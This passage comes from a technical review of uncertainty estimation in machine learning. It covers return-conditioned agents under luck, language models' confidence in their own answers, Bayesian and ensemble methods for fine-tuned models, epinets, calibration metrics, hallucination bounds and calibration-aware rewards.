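| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simplified 2048 (a sliding-tile game) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
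| Connect Four, opponent with a random weakness | Unclear | 0.61 | 0.99 |

The paper reports 0.8 for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four in one place and no more than 0.2 in another. Increasing the data twentyfold, to five million frames, did not improve the Decision Transformer on 2048. ESPER depends on a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its clustering can be sensitive to training settings.

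Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards, and that two very different behaviours can have the same average return. Their method instead conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future. They constrain this summary so that it carries no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide. A second network estimates the average return for each summary, and the agent picks the summary with the highest estimate. If training succeeds perfectly, that estimate equals the average return the agent achieves.

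This method came close to the best possible score on the two-machine problem above. It also did well in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent slips at random. When 70% of the recorded FrozenLake actions were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while the new method still performed reasonably well. The difference disappeared when the data came from nearly expert play.

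Optimal-action labels avoid the luck problem because taking the sure 10 points is the best action on average, however often someone happens to win the gamble. They avoid self-delusion only if the actions in the context came from a policy that didn't know the task. A randomly chosen door carries no information about where the prize is, so a model trained on such contexts learns to rely on what was behind the door. If the expert had chosen the doors in the context, the opened door would always match the label, and the model would learn to treat its own guesses as evidence of where the prize is.

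### Do language models treat their own answers as evidence?

People wrote most pretraining text, and they often knew things they did not state. A language model learns to draw conclusions from what these writers say. Ortega and colleagues argue that it will draw the same conclusions from its own sentences unless training teaches it to tell its own sentences from theirs.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the two answers. With the answer hidden and no new information, average confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have. With the answer visible, it was 0.21 too high,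 and the model never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

This effect resembles self-delusion but may have a different cause. It vanished when Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model. A model that simply mistook its own words for an expert's would be expected to show the effect under either attribution. The model also wasn't just copying the visible answer. In an easy task about even numbers, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they had not.

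Copying does seem to explain most of a related effect in very small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on calls to software tools. After a call failed, the models' average probability of repeating it, out of four candidate actions, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the presence of the call's text mattered more than what the model learned about the result. The effect was milder in larger models of the same family.

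*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines how a model's earlier errors, when they remain in its context, affect its later steps. Asking models to check their work did not fully remove the effect. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns improved performance, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on older information.

An agent can sometimes recover even with mistakes in its history. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, so the difference doesn't prove that the agents learned from the earlier recovery.

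## What uncertainty does a single trained network leave out?

Training a Transformer produces one set of weights. Its predictions can average over the tasks that might have produced the context, but not over other weights that would have fit the training data about as well. They also leave out tasks absent from that data. Either omission can make the model confidently wrong, even if it predicts its training tasks perfectly.

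### A coin that was never in the bag

Take the earlier bag, in which half the coins are fair and the other half land heads 90% of the time, and a model that has learned to predict these coins perfectly. Someone now gives it flips from a coin that lands heads only 10% of the time, and the first ten are all tails. A fair coin is about ten million times as likely to do this as a 90% coin, so the model becomes certain that the coin is fair:

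| Tails in a row | Probability that the coin is fair | Predicted chance of heads | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) | Prediction from a uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.147 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.567 | 0.076 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.503 | 0.004 | 0.200 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.500 | under 0.000001 | 0.083 |

The epistemic uncertainty has almost vanished, but the prediction is still far from the true value of 0.1. Its average log loss is 1 bit per flip, compared with 0.47 for someone who knew the coin's bias, and more flips don't reduce it. A posterior only compares hypotheses with one another, so it doesn't show when all of them fit badly. A fair coin produces ten tails in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so that result is a reason to suspect a bad fit.

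A single trained network also leaves out uncertainty about its weights. Suppose biased coins land heads 90% of the time, the other coins are fair, and the training set contains only 20 long records, 14 of them from biased coins. The network minimizes its training loss by treating 70% of the coins in the bag as biased, which gives heads a 0.78 chance on the first flip. But the 20 records are also compatible with shares from about 50% to 85%, which give first-flip chances from 0.70 to 0.84. The network outputs only 0.78, without this range. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for hyperparameters.

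A full Bayesian treatment would average over the weights w as well, using their posterior given the training data D:

p(y | h, D) = ∫ p(y | h, w) p(w | D) dw

As Gillis and Trappenberg explain, nobody can compute this integral exactly for any but the simplest networks, so every practical method approximates it.

Even the exact integral might not help with the 10% coin. Of a million training records, about 500 begin with ten tails, almost all from fair coins, so any well-trained network would predict about 0.5 after ten tails. Thirty tails in a row almost certainly never occur in the records, so networks that agree after ten tails might disagree after thirty. That disagreement would at least show that the input is unfamiliar.

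### Which prior does a Transformer learn?

Real training data contain a finite number of tasks. By the log-loss argument, the ideal predictor for such data has a prior that gives zero probability to any task not among them. A model that minimised its loss perfectly would therefore handle new tasks as badly as the model above handles the 10% coin.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Transformers learn this narrow prior. Each task was a list of eight numbers that defined a linear function, and the network saw up to 16 noisy examples of the function in its context. The network was trained only on a fixed set of tasks drawn from a normal distribution. The paper then compared it with two exact Bayesian predictors, one with the fixed set as its prior and the other with the whole normal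 distribution. The second predictor is equivalent to ridge regression.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the narrow predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data per task pushed it back towards the narrow predictor. Above the threshold, more data brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost optimally because it did not reach the lowest possible training loss.

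Raventós and colleagues also built a Bayesian predictor whose prior spread out around each training task by an optimal amount. The network still outperformed it on new tasks, so it was doing more than smoothing over the tasks it had seen. The threshold number of tasks rose only roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, although the number needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, while making a small network larger raised it.

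Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these results as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A list of thousands of tasks gives a lower training loss, but ridge regression is a much simpler rule. They model the network's predictions as a weighted average of the two predictors, with

log odds of the narrow predictor = γN^(1−α) × (its advantage in loss) − (its extra complexity)

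where N is the amount of training. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, with an exponent β that sets how heavily complexity counts. Adding tasks makes the list more complex and reduces its advantage, which favours the general rule. Further training favours the list. After fitting only α, β and γ, they could predict the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression. Wider networks penalised complexity less and relied more on the list.

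In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also found that networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and later specialise to their training tasks. They explain this by a similar trade-off and measure the complexity of the trained networks themselves.

A case close to the coins shows how much data each prior requires. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained one-layer Transformers on documents whose tokens came from one of D fixed distributions, called topics, over K possible tokens. For a completely new topic, the best prediction after t tokens is

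(number of times the token has appeared + 1)/(t + K)

With K = 2, this is the (h + 1)/(n + 2) rule for a coin. In experiments with 64 possible tokens, a network trained on 32 topics predicted those topics almost perfectly, but on new topics it did worse than giving every token the same probability. A network trained on 8,192 topics followed the general rule above on both old and new topics.

Cagnetta and Christensen show that the amount of data needed to learn the general rule doesn't depend on the number of topics, because the same rule applies to all of them. Learning the specific topics takes more training tokens than there are unknown probabilities, or about D × K. With enough topics, the network therefore learns the general rule first, but given more data it eventually replaces that rule with the specific topics. They conclude that this is inevitable unless something limits the network's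 parameters or its training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a simpler model, where test loss rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100.

This seems to conflict with the results of Raventós and colleagues, whose networks kept the general rule above the threshold even in much longer training runs. Lack of data probably doesn't explain this, because their standard runs used 128 million sequences, which at 32,768 tasks comes to several thousand examples for every number that defines a task. Limited capacity or the training process probably kept the networks from learning the list. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that the general rule is stable at all, because in their experiments even networks trained on very many tasks drifted slowly towards the narrow predictor.

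Raventós and colleagues call the general behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the ideal predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian under a broader prior. For epistemic uncertainty, the breadth of the prior matters more than whether the behaviour is called Bayesian. A model that has stored D topics becomes nearly certain which topic the text comes from after a number of tokens proportional to log D. Under the general rule, the epistemic uncertainty after a large number of tokens t is about (K − 1)/2t nats, where K is the number of possible tokens. With 64 possible tokens, it is still 0.05 nats after 640 tokens. The narrow model becomes certain faster, but its certainty is justified only if the true topic is one of the D it has stored.

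Nobody knows how to divide a large language model's training text into tasks, let alone count them, so these thresholds can't show which prior the model applies to a given prompt.

### Training several networks, or approximating them

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles, groups of networks trained from different random starting points, the gold standard for estimating uncertainty about the weights. The networks in an ensemble can reach quite different solutions, whereas methods that need less computation often find only small variations of a single solution.

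Members of an ensemble can still make the same mistake, as they did in Johnson and colleagues' image experiment. They usually learn from the same data, so they may all end up with the same narrow prior.

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and approximates the posterior with a normal distribution that is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones. For a coin with seven heads in ten flips, the best single estimate of its probability of heads is 0.7. At that estimate, the total log loss in nats has a curvature of 10/(0.7 × 0.3) = 47.6. The variance is the reciprocal of the curvature, 0.021, which gives a standard deviation of 0.145, compared with 0.131 for the exact posterior under a uniform prior.

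Variational methods instead learn a distribution over the weights during training. In the simplest version, each weight has a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of parameters. Gillis and Trappenberg report that computationally intensive sampling methods, which come closer to the true posterior, often give substantially different results from the faster approximations.

### Fine-tuned language models

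Both approaches take a lot of computation for a whole language model, so researchers usually apply them to a small adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to some of the original matrices. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often makes models overconfident, so a posterior over the adapter's weights could be useful.

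*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes the adapter random. It learns a distribution over small matrices and expands each sample from it into a full adapter, so every sample gives a slightly different model. It then averages the predictions of several such models.

They compared it with other methods on Llama-2-7B, using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the table, times are relative to ordinary LoRA and errors are in percentage points. WinoGrande-S tests commonsense reasoning and ARC-C contains science questions. The law column shows models fine-tuned on a different set of science questions and then tested on law:

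| Method | Training time | Inference time | WinoGrande-S | ARC-C | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary LoRA | 1 | 1 | 30.8 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| Temperature scaling | About 1 | About 1 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 22.7 |
| Three checkpoints from one run | 1 | 3 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.12 | 4.36 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 23.9 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 1.23 | 2.79 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 16.5 |

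A true ensemble of three separately trained adapters would triple the training time, memory and inference time. Bayesian-LoRA's headline 84% reduction in calibration error comes from WinoGrande-S alone. The Laplace approximation did better on ARC-C, and also on engineering questions, where its error was 12.8 points against 20.4 for Bayesian-LoRA.

Temperature scaling, the most informative comparison, divides all of a model's scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. It doesn't model uncertainty about the weights, yet it achieved much of the improvement and had the lowest calibration error in the table for ARC-C. Lower calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the right posterior over the weights, since making every answer less confident can produce the same result.

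Unfamiliar subjects remained difficult for every method. The ordinary model answered only 37% of the law questions correctly, and its confidence was off by 35 points on average. Bayesian-LoRA reduced that gap to 16.5 points, still more than three times its gap on WinoGrande-S.

The gains were smaller on a larger model. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-30B, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the calibration error from 9.0 points to 6.3, compared with 7.1 for the Laplace approximation. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a simpler kind of randomness in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. They switch parts of the adapter on and off at random and report excellent calibration with no loss of accuracy.

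All these posteriors cover only what the model learned in fine-tuning. The ordinary adapter in Lin and colleagues' resource comparison has 4.5 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model's total. The other weights stay fixed, so if the model learned something false in pretraining, every sample from the posterior starts with the same error.

### Adding a small network that represents ignorance

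An epistemic neural network can represent its uncertainty without a distribution over all its weights. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the network an extra random input z, called the epistemic index. If the network's prediction changes with z, it is uncertain in a way that more data could resolve.

Their example is a drawing that the network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. If people are evenly split, the prediction should be 50% for each label at every z. If the network hasn't learned what people say, it could predict "rabbit" with certainty for half the values of z and "duck" for the rest. As with the earlier coins, the two cases give the same prediction for one label but different predictions for pairs of labels.

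Osband and colleagues prove that a network can have a nearly optimal log loss on single labels and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. They also prove that a low log loss on joint predictions, which cover several labels at once, guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

Their design, the epinet, is a small addition to an ordinary network:

output = ordinary network(x) + learned part(x, z) + fixed random part(x, z)

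The fixed part shifts the output by a different amount for each z. Training adjusts the learned part to cancel these shifts on inputs that resemble the training data, because otherwise the predictions would be wrong for some values of z. Training doesn't enforce this cancellation on unfamiliar inputs, so the predictions there vary with z. Osband and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear problem with suitable random noise added to the training targets, this procedure approaches the exact posterior as the number of dimensions of z increases.

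On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, adding an epinet to a pretrained network gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks. The combined network had fewer parameters than two members of the ensemble, and its accuracy on single images was almost the same as before. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the advantage in joint predictions persists on inputs that differ from the training data. However, the designer chooses the size of the epinet's fixed random part, so the amount of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on that choice.

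The largest practical gain with a language model comes from choosing which data to collect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) added 100 small output networks to a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, increasing its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and the system requested a comparison of the two for which the 100 networks' predictions differed most.

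For a question about a comment's sentiment, the least useful pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral." With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched standard offline training with 200,000.

Modeling uncertainty accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The method also updated both models as comparisons arrived, and this alone did much better than offline training. A larger model simulated the human choices. The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for a million comparisons is an extrapolation. The 100 networks represent uncertainty about what people prefer, and Asghari and colleagues leave uncertainty about the language model itself to future work.

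### When a network suddenly generalises

Disagreement between plausible networks can also show when a model has learned a general rule. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new examples until, after much more training, it suddenly improves on them. Qchohi and Rossi tracked uncertainty about the weights through this change in the modular arithmetic experiment described earlier, using a variational method and a last-layer Laplace approximation.

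Estimated epistemic uncertainty collapsed around the time the network began to generalise. It also fell sharply once the training data included 256 or more tasks, which is when the networks began to solve new tasks with familiar inputs. This is plausibly because many settings of the weights can memorise the training examples but give different answers on other inputs, whereas networks that have learned the rule give the same answers. Qchohi and Rossi propose measuring this disagreement to detect generalisation without labelled test data.

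Qchohi and Rossi found that the Transformer's uncertainty peaked before its accuracy rose. They support this with a much simpler model, Bayesian linear regression, in which an answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance. In that model, uncertainty about whether the answer is correct peaks when the excess loss is about 1.1 times the tolerance, but accuracy reaches 95% only when the excess loss has fallen to an eighth of the tolerance. They warn against assuming that the pattern holds for larger models or for language.

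Low disagreement doesn't guarantee correct answers, even in this experiment. When both the task and the inputs were new, networks trained with the variational method did well only with the largest shares of training data, even though their epistemic uncertainty had already dropped at 256 tasks. The "aleatoric" term, which here includes uncertainty about the task, stayed high.

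## Do a language model's probabilities match how often it is right?

A common way to check a language model's confidence in its answers is to test its calibration. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right.

An ideal next-step predictor passes this test on its training distribution. But in the earlier bag-of-coins example, a model that always predicts a 0.7 chance of heads also passes, because 70% of the recorded flips are heads. Its predictions contain no information about which coin is in use.

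### Calibrated but uninformative

Researchers usually compute the expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 45 of the 50 easy questions right and 15 of the 50 hard ones, but they differ in confidence:

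| Model | Confidence, easy questions | Confidence, hard questions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 99% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because its confidence always equals its average accuracy, but that constant confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

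Model C is badly overconfident but ranks its answers as well as model B does. A developer could correct its overconfidence by replacing 99% with 90% and 80% with 30%, but no such replacement would help model A. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

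*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, and the result was something like model A. The training pushed the model towards random guessing. Its calibration error fell almost to zero, but it answered only 25% of the questions correctly.

None of these measures separates ignorance from randomness. Most of the tests below use questions with one fixed answer, where low confidence should reflect missing knowledge or too little computation, so they don't show whether a model would detect real randomness.

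### Asking a model about its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, it took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. However, calibration also depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and the largest model chose that option too rarely.

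Open-ended questions have no lettered options, so Kadavath and colleagues introduced two other measures:

- P(True) is the model's probability that an answer it has already written is true. The researchers put the answer into a new prompt and ask the model to label it true or false.
- P(IK), short for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before it has written any answer. To train this prediction, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were right.

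Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than average. Showing the model five of its own answers for comparison also helped, mainly on short-answer tasks. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model can't normally tell its own text from someone else's. Ortega and colleagues identified the same problem in agents that treat their own actions as evidence.

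P(IK) is closer to a measure of missing knowledge. It rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, as it should if the model is missing less information. But it could still partly measure how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model's P(IK) predicted its own success only slightly better than the other model's.

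P(IK) transferred unevenly to new tasks. The table compares training on trivia questions alone with training on all four tasks:

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, all four | Brier, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

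After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its confidence levels were wrong. On story completion, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, but that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made its calibration significantly worse. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same problem in a model trained with human feedback, and largely fixed it on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two answer options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. Since the same temperature worked on all three tests, the model seems to have kept much of its information about which answers were likely to be right.

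Calibration also varied widely between models of that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical exam questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities.

### Why token prediction might calibrate whole answers

The log loss scores individual tokens, but a model can spread the probability of one answer over several phrasings, such as "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample 50 responses and group them by meaning. They use the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and check whether that group's answer is right.

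Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration in this sense can emerge from ordinary pretraining, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple change. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probabilities of all phrasings of its top answer so that they total 60% would reduce its log loss by about 0.033 bits per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, lowers the loss.

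However, the model has to make that adjustment one token at a time. An answer about Paris might begin with "The" or "It's", so the model needs to estimate from the start how likely it is to end up saying Paris. It doesn't need the right answer to make this estimate. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates, the adjustment takes only a small extra calculation, but it is a conjecture that training will find it.

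This account predicts that base models, which have only been pretrained, are well calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't cover models after reinforcement learning, which replaces the log loss with a reward. It also doesn't cover cases where a model reasons step by step about a hard problem, because the model can't predict its final answer before doing the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of factual or mathematical questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. More accurate models were no better calibrated, whereas they were in the multiple-choice tests by Kadavath and colleagues. A weak model can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be well calibrated, if its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

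They also tested the proposed mechanism by training a small adapter to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions the adapter predicted well also tended to be well calibrated. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data, so it allows for miscalibration on questions about popular misconceptions.

### How rewards and reasoning change confidence

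Rewarding a model for right answers can make its probabilities less calibrated. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, matching each answer's chance of being right. If each right answer earns 1 point, the model earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points on average, but it would earn 0.7 by always giving the first answer. Training therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

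Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, and their results fit this explanation. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies, both trained with the log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third version was significantly miscalibrated. It had been trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. Calibration therefore seems to depend more on the training objective than on whether the training comes before or after the model becomes an assistant, though this comparison covers only one family of models.

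Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the others scatter among different wrong ones, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set.

Developers can repair some of this damage. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, temperature scaling reduced a DPO-trained model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, and fine-tuning that also targeted calibration reduced it to 0.024. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the pretrained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, without changing any weights.

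More recent models can still be badly calibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the confidence that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano stated in words. On Humicroedit, a dataset about humour in edited headlines, their calibration errors were 0.329 and 0.270. On ratings of one aspect of emotion, they were 0.624 and 0.446. Three of the four correction methods, fitted to labelled examples, reduced all these errors to about 0.03 or less.

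On Humicroedit, the corrected confidence still had a Brier score of about 0.235 for both models. Always reporting the average accuracy scores 0.25 at worst, so the corrected confidence improved on that by at most about 0.015. Like model A, it was calibrated but contained very little information about which answers were right. The models were small and the tasks partly subjective, so these figures are a poor guide to how larger systems handle factual questions.

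### Why calibrated models still make things up

Suppose someone asks a base model for the birthday of a person who never appears in its training data. Its best prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from it is wrong about 364 times out of 365. A reader who sees only the sampled date can't see the probabilities, which reflect the model's lack of information.

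In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Their theory connects generating text to a classification problem. Take an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

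rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements/possible errors) − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often real text and the model's own text exceed the probability threshold. By an argument like the one from Nakkiran and colleagues, pretraining should make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. If a model can't separate true statements from false ones, it must therefore generate false ones.

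For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they derive a bound from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates how much probability belongs to cases not yet seen. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. If s is 20%, there are 364 wrong dates and δ is zero, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for a million. An earlier version of the theory, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers.

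The older title makes the result sound more general than it is. Calibration here means that the text a model generates closely matches its training text, including in how often people state a fact instead of admitting ignorance. An assistant that said "I don't know" whenever its confidence was low would not be calibrated in this sense, even if its confidence matched its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them by declining any question it couldn't answer with those tools.

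Some errors don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers this way.

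They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

Suppose a calibrated model is 95% confident on 60 questions and 30% confident on another 40. It can get 57 of the first group and 12 of the second right. The table compares answering everything with answering only the first group:

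| Strategy | Wrong answers | Score, ordinary grading | Score, 50% target (penalty 1) | Score, 75% target (penalty 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 31 | 69 | 38 | −24 |
| Answer only when 95% confident | 3 | 57 | 54 | 48 |

Ordinary grading gives guessing a higher score than the cautious strategy, even though guessing makes ten times as many errors. With a stated target of 50% or 75%, the cautious strategy scores higher. At a target of 20%, guessing would score higher again, as it should, because even the uncertain answers are right 30% of the time.

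The cautious strategy requires more than calibration. A calibrated model that assigned 69% confidence to every answer would answer every question at the 50% target and none at the 75% target, scoring 38 and 0. To score higher, it must assign lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

The scoring argument correctly describes the best strategy for a test-taker, but it doesn't measure how much benchmark grading contributes to hallucinations in real models, whose developers may also train them for other goals. Experiments that change the training reward test the effect of incentives more directly.

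### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason, give an answer and then state its confidence q as a number. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

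Replacing the Brier score in RLCR's reward with the log loss could favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would score 0. RLCR avoids this problem, but it doesn't train a model to abstain. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, so the user or another program has to decide when the stated confidence is too low.

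Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
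| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers scores almost exactly the same as a model that claims 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA equals its error rate of 37%, and its AUROC is 0.50. Its calibration error is lower than the base model's only because it gets more answers right.

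That model's token probabilities still contained some information about whether its answers were correct. Averaged over each answer, they had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, the highest of any method tested, but a calibration error of 0.36. They were far too high overall, but they separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than the model's stated confidence did.

On HotpotQA, RLCR made the model's stated confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely, with a calibration error seven times as high as on HotpotQA. But its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well, since the AUROC barely fell. The model had therefore learned something about when its answers were likely to be wrong that also applied outside HotpotQA.

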